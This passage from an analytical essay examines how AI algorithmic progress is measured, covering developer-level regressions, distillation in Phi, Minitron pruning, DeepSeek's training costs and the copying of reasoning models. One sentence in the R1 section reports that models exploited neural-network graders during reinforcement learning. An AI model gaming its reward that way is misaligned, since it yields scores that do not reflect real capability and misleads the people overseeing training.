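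Data suppliers are the hardest case. Epoch AI reports that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining model designs from GPT-2 to the 2024 model OLMo 2 with datasets of different ages. Better data accounted for most of the gain, though they called it naive to conclude that work on models had mattered much less.

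If this is right, part of the field's residual comes from data that labs bought from outside experts and that nobody subtracted as an input. This matters for forecasts because a lab that automated its own research would not automatically get more of that data.

Pooling also adds up the labs' research inputs, including duplicated work. Suppose three secretive labs each spend 100 researcher-years finding the same method. The field's input is then 300 researcher-years for one method, when 100 would have been enough if the labs had shared the work. Secrecy therefore lowers the industry's return on research through duplicated work as well as through smaller spillover pools.

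Estimates also depend on whose efficiency they count. If the leader's efficiency doubles in a year while two followers copy enough to quadruple theirs, the best lab has improved 2x and the (geometric) average lab 3.2x. The 2024 study fitted one trend to all its models, so its 3x is closer to an average. The 6x in the 2025 study describes the record-holders, but different labs hold the record at different times. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would grow 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) give the example as a warning. OpenAI and xAI needed different amounts of compute for similar results, and the change of leader made that difference look like growth.

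Such jumps should average out over a decade, but they may not over a year or two, since the ten best models in the 2025 study were within about four months' progress of each other.

A large dataset contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Ho and colleagues (2024) used at most three models per paper, because models from one paper often share innovations. But labs share innovations too. If a hundred models switch to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, they all provide evidence about the same innovation. When the researchers analyzed only models that were not transformers, they still found a doubling time of about nine months, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include zero progress.

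### Testing innovations one at a time

All these estimates come from comparing finished models and inferring how much the methods contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the methods directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers with one modern component at a time replaced by an older one, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss.

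Most components gave gains of less than 2x, and those gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7x improvement over an LSTM, a type of network that was standard before the transformer, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs that use only part of the network at a time brought the total to about 76x, far short of 22,000x.

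The researchers looked for the missing gains at larger scales. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted the equation

L − E = A × F^(−α)

to each type, where F is again training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Because the transformer's loss falls faster, its advantage grows by a factor of about 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or 2.4, each time its compute rises tenfold. In the experiments themselves, the advantage grew from 8x to 29x as the researchers set a more demanding target for loss.

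Extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023, the fitted lines imply a 352x gain from switching to transformers. A better balance between model size and training text, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all other changes add a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The first two changes, which are worth more at larger scales, account for 88 percent of that gain when measured in logarithms. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain over the same years might be only 20x.

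These numbers depend on extrapolating the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the gap between the exponents is up to 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the fitted lines held fixed at a point within the experimental range. Cunningham and colleagues still consider the evidence conclusive that algorithmic progress brings larger gains at larger scales. Epoch AI is more cautious, and notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent progress would. The experiments strongly support the claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they provide much weaker evidence of how large that advantage is today.

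If the advantage does grow, a field-wide rate can rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models with one fixed modern design and more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Any figure for yearly progress therefore needs a stated baseline, which few have.

A field-wide estimate of algorithmic progress should also be reported with the rate of compute growth over the same period. The field's efficiency rose while its compute was growing very quickly. If compute growth slowed, measured efficiency growth could slow too, even if researchers were as productive as before. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this as weak evidence against projecting past rates of algorithmic progress into the future.

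The two corrections move the estimated return to research in opposite directions. Under the naive method, replacing 3x a year with 10x roughly doubles the estimate, because the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3. Removing the gains that came from larger training runs lowers the estimate, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

Scale also affects how much labs gain from each other's research. Any lab could read the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, but on these estimates a lab with a large computing budget gained far more from it than a lab with a small one. Two labs with equal access to outside research can therefore have very different residuals, and the one with more chips will appear to have better researchers.

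## A comparison of 809 language models by developer

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) let efficiency differ between developers as well as over time, rather than fitting a single trend to the whole field. This is the most direct attempt so far to separate the progress labs share from the advantages of particular labs.

### The regression, term by term

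The data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, ran until March 2025. The researchers measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and adjusted scores so that guessing earns zero. They left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use to answer. The results may not hold for reasoning models, which have since become the leading labs' main products.

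The regression is

Y = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Y is the log-odds of a model's score y, or ln(y / (1 − y)), and β₀ is a constant. Training compute, c, is again 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Multiplying compute by ten adds β_c to Y. In the full sample β_c is 0.789, which raises a score of 30 percent to 49 percent, or a score of 80 percent to 90 percent.

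δ is the period effect, the average gain at equal compute for all models released in the same period. The study divides the two and a half years into three periods and uses the first, October 2022 to September 2023, as the baseline. ν is the developer effect, a developer's average performance advantage at equal compute and release period. Ten main developers have their own effects, and the rest fall into three groups according to how much compute their models used. Small other developers are the baseline. ε is whatever remains, meaning how much better or worse a model scores than its compute, period and developer would predict.

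To make the effects easier to interpret, the researchers convert them into compute factors:

M = 10^(effect / β_c)

Microsoft's effect, for example, is 1.407. A tenfold increase in compute has an effect of 0.789, so Microsoft's advantage equals 1.407/0.789, or 1.78, tenfold increases. Since 10^1.78 is about 60, a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score.

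This conversion divides by β_c and raises ten to the result, so it magnifies errors in β_c. The 95 percent confidence interval for β_c runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. If Microsoft's effect is held at 1.407, its compute factor could be from 16x to about 2,600x.

### Gaps between labs and within them

The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692, which converts to 7.5x. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year, close to the 3x from the 2024 study of published models. But the effect for the middle period, 0.702, is slightly larger than the one for the last. On these estimates, all the shared progress came between the first period and the second.

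The developer factors vary much more:

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5x |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23x |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7x |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6x |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5x |
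| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3x |

Models from the same developer also differ a lot. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of ε uses compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th, which is more than the 27-fold gap between Nvidia and DeepSeek. On a second benchmark, of difficult mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold and shared progress is 11-fold. Some of the spread comes from experiments and from models tuned for special purposes. Some may come from labs getting better or worse relative to their rivals, because the regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years.

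Mertens and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. They add the factors to the regression in every possible order and average each one's contribution to the fit. In the full sample, compute explains 32 percent of the variation, and 47 percent remains unexplained. Across the full sample and three smaller ones, developer effects explain between 14 and 34 percent, and shared progress between 3 and 10 percent.

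Compute matters most at the frontier. The table shows what each factor contributed to the difference between the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It also compares two small models from major developers, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, to show how the compute needed for a modest score fell.

| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
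|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute (log-odds) | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of developer effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of the individual models | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole performance gain at the frontier. The study also attributes 80 to 90 percent of a frontier model's performance to compute, but that figure is less informative because, unlike the change in performance between two models, it depends on the baseline from which an analyst measures compute.

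### The case for slow diffusion

Mertens and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary, so technology may spread between firms more slowly than people often assume. Firms could then profit for some time from methods their rivals lack.

Models with the same compute and release period perform differently depending on who made them, which suggests that labs don't copy one another's methods within weeks. Google, Alibaba, 01.AI, Microsoft and Nvidia all did significantly better per unit of compute than small developers, who could read the same papers and download the same open models. The developer factors change little when quarters, or a smooth trend over months, replace the three periods, so differences in release dates within a period probably don't explain them. The finding also agrees with Jaffe's evidence that firms need to do their own research to benefit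 from other people's.

Slow diffusion would matter most for labs with little compute. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In this regression, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can match the rival only if its methods are ten times as efficient. If methods spread slowly, a lab with little compute can't count on borrowing them, though it could keep any better methods of its own to itself for longer.

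But the size of a gap doesn't show how quickly methods spread. A lab could stay the same distance ahead for years while its rivals copied each of its methods six months later. Converting the gaps into time makes them easier to judge. At 3.5x a year, DeepSeek's factor of 2.3x equals a lead of eight months over small developers, which is plausible. Microsoft's factor equals a lead of more than three years, which is longer than the sample period. It's hard to believe that Microsoft had methods in 2023 that nobody else would find until 2026, so its factor probably includes something other than methods.

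### Estimates for major developers only

The study's appendix repeats the regression for the ten main developers, and then for the smaller and larger halves of their models. The shared progress in each sample follows from the same conversion:

| Sample | Models | Value of ten times more compute (log-odds) | Shared progress, first to last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 7.5x |
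| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 2.2x |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 1.7x |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 51x |

For major developers as a whole, the period effect is 0.307, which corresponds to a 2.2x increase in efficiency (10^(0.307/0.885)). The effect is not statistically significant. With the value of compute held fixed, the confidence interval runs from 0.7x, a decline in efficiency, to about 7x. The 7.5x estimate therefore depends heavily on the other 687 models.

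Many of those models are fine-tuned versions of others. The study traces 770 leaderboard entries to 211 base models, which developers train from scratch and others then fine-tune. For each fine-tuned model, the study used the number of tokens its base model was trained on. A Llama model that someone fine-tuned at home would therefore be counted with Meta's compute and share most of Meta's methods, but would presumably be listed under a small developer's name.

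This may be why shared progress looks so much larger in the full sample. When hobbyists and small companies switched from an old base model to a better one, their scores rose by more than the extra compute could explain. The regression counts the unexplained part as progress common to the whole field, though much of it may have come from a few labs that published their weights. The baseline for every developer factor is also a group of models that already incorporate much of the major labs' research.

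The estimate is 1.7x for smaller models and 51x for larger ones, a difference in the direction that would be expected if progress depends on scale. A single compute factor can't describe progress of that kind. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the value of compute changed over time. It rose from 0.642 in the first period to 0.802 in the last, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the test is inconclusive.

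With only 61 models in each half, some results make no sense. Among larger models, Nvidia appears to be the comparison group, and every other developer has a large positive effect. The smallest of these effects, Meta's, implies an efficiency about 22,000 times Nvidia's. Nvidia may have had only a few models in that half, at least one of which scored poorly. Yet Nvidia has the highest factor in the full sample, 61x, so that figure does not measure how well it trains models of every size.

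### Uncertain compute figures

The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have standard errors almost as large as the effects. OpenAI's 95 percent interval runs from 0.2x to about 550x when converted to a compute multiplier using the estimated effect of compute. These labs' models used far more compute than the small developers' models in the baseline, so a small error in β_c becomes a large error in their developer effects.

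The standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are much smaller, but probably too small. The researchers grouped the errors by developer, which is sensible for estimating the value of compute. But including an effect for a developer forces that developer's residuals to average zero, so this method largely doesn't account for how few models the effect may depend on.

Large proprietary labs also rarely publish parameter or token counts. For 16 models, the researchers used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models, and acknowledge these are very uncertain. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 rather than 2.9 to the gain over Llama 2 70B, and the model effect improves by the same amount. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's size may therefore partly explain its apparent inefficiency.

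The researchers repeated the analysis without these 16 models and report that compute remains the main source of frontier progress. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, with an adjusted score of 73.2 percent. But the figures for this comparison contain a mistake. The four contributions add up to 1.2, the two scores imply a rise of 1.8, and the table gives a total of 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5.

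The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is a bigger problem. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches the formula's result for all 671 billion parameters. Using 37 billion instead gives about 10^24.5, which is 18 times less. If the estimated effect of compute stayed the same, scaling would then explain only about a quarter of the rise from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. This would also help explain why DeepSeek, a lab known for efficient training, comes last among the ten main developers. If the researchers counted all the parameters of other models with this kind of design, they underestimated those developers too.

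### Phi and the models that taught it

The study counts teacher models as developer-specific technology, along with good datasets, fine-tuning strategies and engineering. If a lab trains its model on text generated by a stronger model, the resulting gain therefore counts as the lab's own advantage. The student model's entry omits the teacher model's compute, as a catch-up rate also does.

Microsoft's best-known models from these years are the Phi series, small models that score unusually well for their size and were trained partly on text that OpenAI's models generated or assessed. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated with GPT-3.5. Training took four days on eight chips. According to a Microsoft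 data summary (2025), GPT-3.5 also wrote the synthetic text for Phi-2, and GPT-4 assessed the web text. In its announcement of that model, *Phi-2*, Microsoft described high-quality data as a key to breaking conventional scaling laws.

In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write that earlier Phi models largely distil the capabilities of GPT-4. They argue that Phi-4 goes further because it beats GPT-4o, which they call its teacher, on graduate-level science questions (56 percent against 51) and competition mathematics (80 against 75). Synthetic text made up 40 percent of the tokens in Phi-4's initial training. Later in training, the team used about 850,000 pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself generated the answers, and GPT-4o judged them.

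Where Phi-4 beats GPT-4o, its teacher model, it must have learned from something besides GPT-4o's answers. Microsoft's researchers filtered their sources carefully and devised new ways to generate exercises, and part of the developer effect surely belongs to them. But the compute formula gives Phi-4 about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the same as Llama 2 70B, and includes none of the compute used for GPT-4o. The regression therefore can't separate Microsoft's research from OpenAI's in the 60x.

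The 60x also depends on the choice of test. On MMLU-Pro, before any adjustment for guessing, Phi-4 scored 70 percent, close to GPT-4o's 73. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3 percent and GPT-4o scored 39. Abdin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained only on synthetic data, which scored 4 points higher than an earlier Phi model on MMLU-Pro but almost 15 points lower on a trivia test. Training on synthetic textbooks seems to prepare models well for exams without teaching them many facts, so a study based on SimpleQA would probably have ranked Microsoft much lower.

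Borrowed research can pass through several labs. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes reusing Phi-4's synthetic data for a smaller model. Nvidia then trained the model described in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) using mathematical dialogues written by Phi-4 and text translated by Alibaba's Qwen3. In a newer sample, Nvidia's developer effect could include work by Microsoft and Alibaba, and some work by OpenAI that reached Nvidia through Microsoft. Microsoft's effect could also mean something different, since Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models.

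### How Nvidia made Minitron

Minitron 4B is the study's example of how far the compute needed for a modest score has fallen. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made it from Nemotron-4 15B, an existing Nvidia model with 15.6 billion parameters. The researchers ran 1,024 samples of text through the larger model to see which parts of the network responded most strongly, removed the least important parts, and retrained the rest to imitate the original model's predictions. The resulting model had 4.2 billion parameters and needed only 94 billion tokens of retraining.

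Most of the small model's ability came from the large one. In one experiment, the team pruned the large model to about 8 billion parameters in several ways and retrained each version briefly. The pruned versions' losses fell to about 2.05 to 2.16, while the loss of a similarly sized network that started from random values fell only to 3.95.

The study lists Minitron 4B's training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP. Multiplying 6 by 4.2 billion parameters and 94 billion tokens gives the same figure, so it covers only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the larger original model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 316 times more. The figure also omits some of the retraining compute, because the original model had to process the same 94 billion tokens to produce predictions for the small model to imitate. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, that adds 2.9 × 10^21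 FLOP, more than the 2.4 × 10^21 from the formula.

Minitron took 50 times less compute than Flan-UL2 if its total excludes the original model, but six times more if the total includes it. Counting all of the original model's compute is too harsh, because Nvidia could also use that model itself and made an 8-billion-parameter version from it. Muralidharan and colleagues provide a fairer figure. They calculate that producing all three models this way took 1.8 times less compute than training each from scratch, which is a useful saving but far smaller than 50-fold.

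In this case the teacher model was Nvidia's, so the hidden input came from Nvidia too. But labs can also prune other companies' open models. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) cites a 2024 Nvidia guide to turning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into a 4-billion-parameter Minitron. An analyst who counted only the retraining of such a model would mistake Meta's research and compute for Nvidia's efficiency.

The two highest developer factors are therefore weak evidence for slow diffusion. Microsoft's may even be evidence against it, since a company other than OpenAI was using GPT-4 to prepare training data within a year of the model's release. Without Microsoft and Nvidia, the factors for main developers range from 2.3x to 23x. That range is still wide enough to suggest that some methods spread slowly, though teacher models and errors in compute estimates may also explain part of it.

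### Why period effects hide spillovers

The regression could not show how much labs learn from one another even if all the compute figures were correct and no lab used a teacher model, because a period effect absorbs every gain that reaches all labs at once. This is the reflection problem again, since the labs may have read the same paper, found the same method separately or all trained for the test.

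In an invented example, two labs start out equally efficient. A year later, lab A is 8 times more efficient and lab B is 2 times more efficient. Lab B may have done no useful research and learned everything from lab A's papers, or the labs may have kept their work secret and lab B made its own discoveries. The regression gives the same answer in both cases. The period effect is the average gain in logarithms, which makes shared progress 4x, even if the labs shared nothing. Lab A's lead is 1x in the first year and 4x in the second, so its developer effect is the average of the two in logarithms, or 2x.

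The period effect therefore combines the gain from a shared pool of research with the average gain from labs' own research. The developer effect includes lasting differences between labs, whether they come from more research, better access to outside ideas or a stronger teacher. Since the regression has no measure of research, it cannot estimate the own return b or the pool coefficient c.

The regression can still rank labs by how much compute they need for a given score, if the compute figures are right and the models are similar in size. To tell the two versions of lab B's year apart, an analyst would need to know what lab B's researchers had learned from lab A, and when. That information is rarely public, but in a few cases labs have published enough for outsiders to compare the original method with the copies.

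## DeepSeek and the copying of reasoning models

DeepSeek is a Chinese lab that has described its training methods in unusual detail. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight language model that came close to the best American models. DeepSeek said V3 cost $5.6 million to train, which made the lab look far more efficient than its rivals. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview four months earlier. Because OpenAI had kept its method secret, R1 looked like a rapid copy.

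### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek gave this breakdown in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
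| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These figures are believable. V3's final run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the parameters it uses for each token. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (early 2025), the chips ran at about 23 percent of their theoretical maximum, so the run was, if anything, expensive for a model of this design. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

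But the $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and all experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate, and that the company had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. In a year, 20,000 chips could provide 175 million chip-hours, more than 60 times what training V3 took. Research accounts for only part of the difference, since DeepSeek also runs its models for customers and shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which uses them for trading.

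The total probably also leaves out the training of a teacher model. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason using a then-unreleased model from the R1 series, and 5,000 hours of post-training can hardly include that model's training.

These omissions matter for estimating DeepSeek's return to research, because the $5.6 million includes none of what the company spent on finding its methods. They don't affect the calculation of V3's algorithmic efficiency as C/T, which uses the compute of the final run, which DeepSeek reported.

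### Where V3's methods came from

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations in V3's initial training and traces each to its source. DeepSeek had developed five of them, though that count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

Three of the five are clearly DeepSeek's. To write each new token, a language model uses stored data about all the earlier ones. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses this data, so the model needs less memory to run. DeepSeekMoE is a version of mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into many small parts called experts. Most of V3's layers have 256 experts, of which eight process each token, plus one more that processes every token. If most tokens go to the same few experts, the rest are wasted. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty that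 could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts a small bias for each expert after every training step, so that overloaded experts receive fewer tokens and underused ones more.

The other two began elsewhere. Researchers at Meta had trained models to predict several tokens ahead, and DeepSeek built its own version. Researchers at OpenAI had trained models to fill in text missing from the middle of a passage, and DeepSeek ran its own tests of the method. Barnett estimated the compute behind each innovation from the published experiments:

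| Technique | Introduced by | Original experiments (FLOP) | DeepSeek's later experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | – |
| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | – |
| Balancing experts with a bias | DeepSeek, 2024 | 2.8 × 10^21 | – |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | OpenAI, 2022 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 8.6 × 10^22 |

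DeepSeek's own experiments add up to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used in V3's final run. Barnett regards such figures as lower bounds, since papers often leave out failed experiments.

DeepSeek also used a lot of compute on methods it borrowed. It used nearly half as much on multi-token prediction as Meta had used on the original, and more to test fill-in-the-middle than OpenAI had used to introduce it. One likely reason is that a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so a lab that borrows it has to test it again.

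Much of the rest came from published research that every lab draws on. V3 relies on Google's transformer, a British university's way of splitting words into tokens, a German university's training method and a memory-saving technique from Microsoft. Meta's Llama 3 uses all four. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones, also builds on published work, though DeepSeek claims to be the first to show that it works in a very large model.

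### A better lab or a falling cost curve

The case for a lab-specific advance is strongest when the comparison is with Meta. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and does much worse on benchmarks, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to methods that Llama lacks. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The regression on 809 models ranked DeepSeek much lower, perhaps because it overstated V3's compute.)

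Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reads the same evidence differently. His January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argues that V3 was at best on trend, an expected point on a cost curve that the whole industry was moving down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and was still better than V3, by what he put at a factor of two in compute. He guessed that costs fall 4x a year, so a model as good as Sonnet trained a year later would cost a quarter as much, and one worse by a factor of two would cost an eighth.

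A rough calculation is consistent with the argument. If Sonnet cost $30 million, which fits Amodei's description, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper. By his account, V3 came close to the performance of American models that were seven to ten months older. At 4x a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that time. Doubling this to allow for V3's lower quality gives a range of 4.5 to 6.3, which includes V3's 5.4.

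The result depends on the assumed trend, which nobody knows precisely. At 3x a year, the expected saving is 3.8x to 5x, and V3 did slightly better than that. At 10x a year, the expected saving is 7.7x to 13.6x, and V3 did worse. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since he headed a competing lab and advocated limits on chip sales to China. But Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion, estimating that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency.

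The two readings can both be true, since DeepSeek could be well ahead of Meta and somewhat behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab's place on the industry's curve also doesn't show whether it made its own innovations or took them from others. Amodei praised V3's engineering as genuinely innovative, and the curve consists of innovations like these. If Anthropic had already found something like MLA and kept it secret, DeepSeek's discovery raised DeepSeek's efficiency but not the frontier's.

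### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It had trained the model to produce long chains of reasoning using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever leads to good answers. Users saw only the final answer.

DeepSeek's researchers describe their method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They began with R1-Zero, which they trained on problems with answers that software could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. The program gave each solution a reward r_i for correctness and format, and then compared it with the rest of the group:

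A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 solutions earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several further stages, partly on cleaned-up examples.

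DeepSeek developed the scoring method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and published it in a paper on mathematical reasoning in early 2024, before o1 appeared. GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, by removing the second model used to predict how much reward to expect. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained. DeepSeek therefore had a suitable algorithm, a strong base model and researchers who had already tried something similar.

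DeepSeek still had to experiment. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the first version of the R1 report records two approaches that failed early in the project. DeepSeek also decided against using a neural network to grade the reasoning problems, because models in large-scale training learned to exploit such graders.

Epoch AI estimated that the final training cost about $1 million, assuming that each step used 65,536 solutions, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each step used 512. Even if every solution had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have written only about a tenth of the two trillion tokens in Epoch AI's calculation, so the cost was probably well below $1 million.

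The low cost helps explain why several labs had reasoning models within months of o1. Amodei considered R1 essentially a replication of o1 and less interesting than V3. He thought reinforcement learning of this kind was at such an early stage that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could build a reasoning model. He expected this to end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. If he was right, the speed at which labs copied o1 is weak evidence of how fast they could copy a method that is expensive from the start.

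According to hearsay mentioned in a footnote to Epoch AI's 2026 essay, Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models even faster, within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The footnote calls this plausible but adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lag would be longer. Anthropic may also have been working on the idea already.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and o1 about 4 × 10^25, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for reinforcement learning. The tenfold gap is therefore mostly a gap between V3 and GPT-4o, which came out seven months before V3. Ordinary efficiency gains of 3x to 10x a year would explain a factor of 1.9 to 3.8 over seven months. The rest could reflect DeepSeek's methods, a difference in quality between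 the base models or an error in the o1 estimate. The gap doesn't show that copying the reasoning method saved compute.

It is also unclear how much of R1 was a copy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. The commenter asked whether the big labs had already known what R1-Zero showed. R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples from people. If OpenAI needed such examples for o1, DeepSeek discovered something new while reproducing a rival's result. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1.

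### What a demonstration reveals

A lab gives its rivals useful information just by showing that a secret method works. Suppose a rival has ten ideas for making a model reason, each costs $10 million to test, and exactly one works. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average and costs $55 million. If the first lab's product makes clear that the method uses reinforcement learning, and only two of the ten ideas do, the average falls to 1.5 tests, or $15 million, so the rival saves $40 million without learning any further details.

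A competitor's demonstration can also persuade a lab to start a project. A project that costs $50 million and has a 10 percent chance of earning $200 million is a bad investment. If a competitor's success raises the chance to 80 percent, it becomes a very good one. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other athletes ran a mile in under four minutes once Roger Bannister had shown it was possible.

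In lab-level accounting, this makes followers look unusually productive at research. The rival's records show $15 million of research spending and a large gain in efficiency, but the cost of any failed approaches the first lab tried appears only in that lab's records.

Protein prediction offers a better measure of how much a demonstration helps imitators, because researchers could score the original and the copy on the same test. David Baker's group at the University of Washington followed AlphaFold 2 with its own program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. Baek and colleagues (2021) begin their paper on RoseTTAFold with AlphaFold 2's performance at a prediction contest, and GeekWire quotes Baker as saying, "Our work is really based on their advances."

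According to Epoch AI, the group knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted structures directly from sets of related protein sequences, and that it used attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer. They did not know its exact architecture, the error measures DeepMind had trained it to reduce, or its training techniques. The remaining gap of roughly ten points between the two programs is only a crude estimate of how much those details contributed, partly because RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP against 3 × 10^21). The seven months are also a best case, since Baker's group had already helped to build one of the leading earlier programs, and a team without that experience would have learned less from the same information.

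### Why copying doesn't close a tenfold gap

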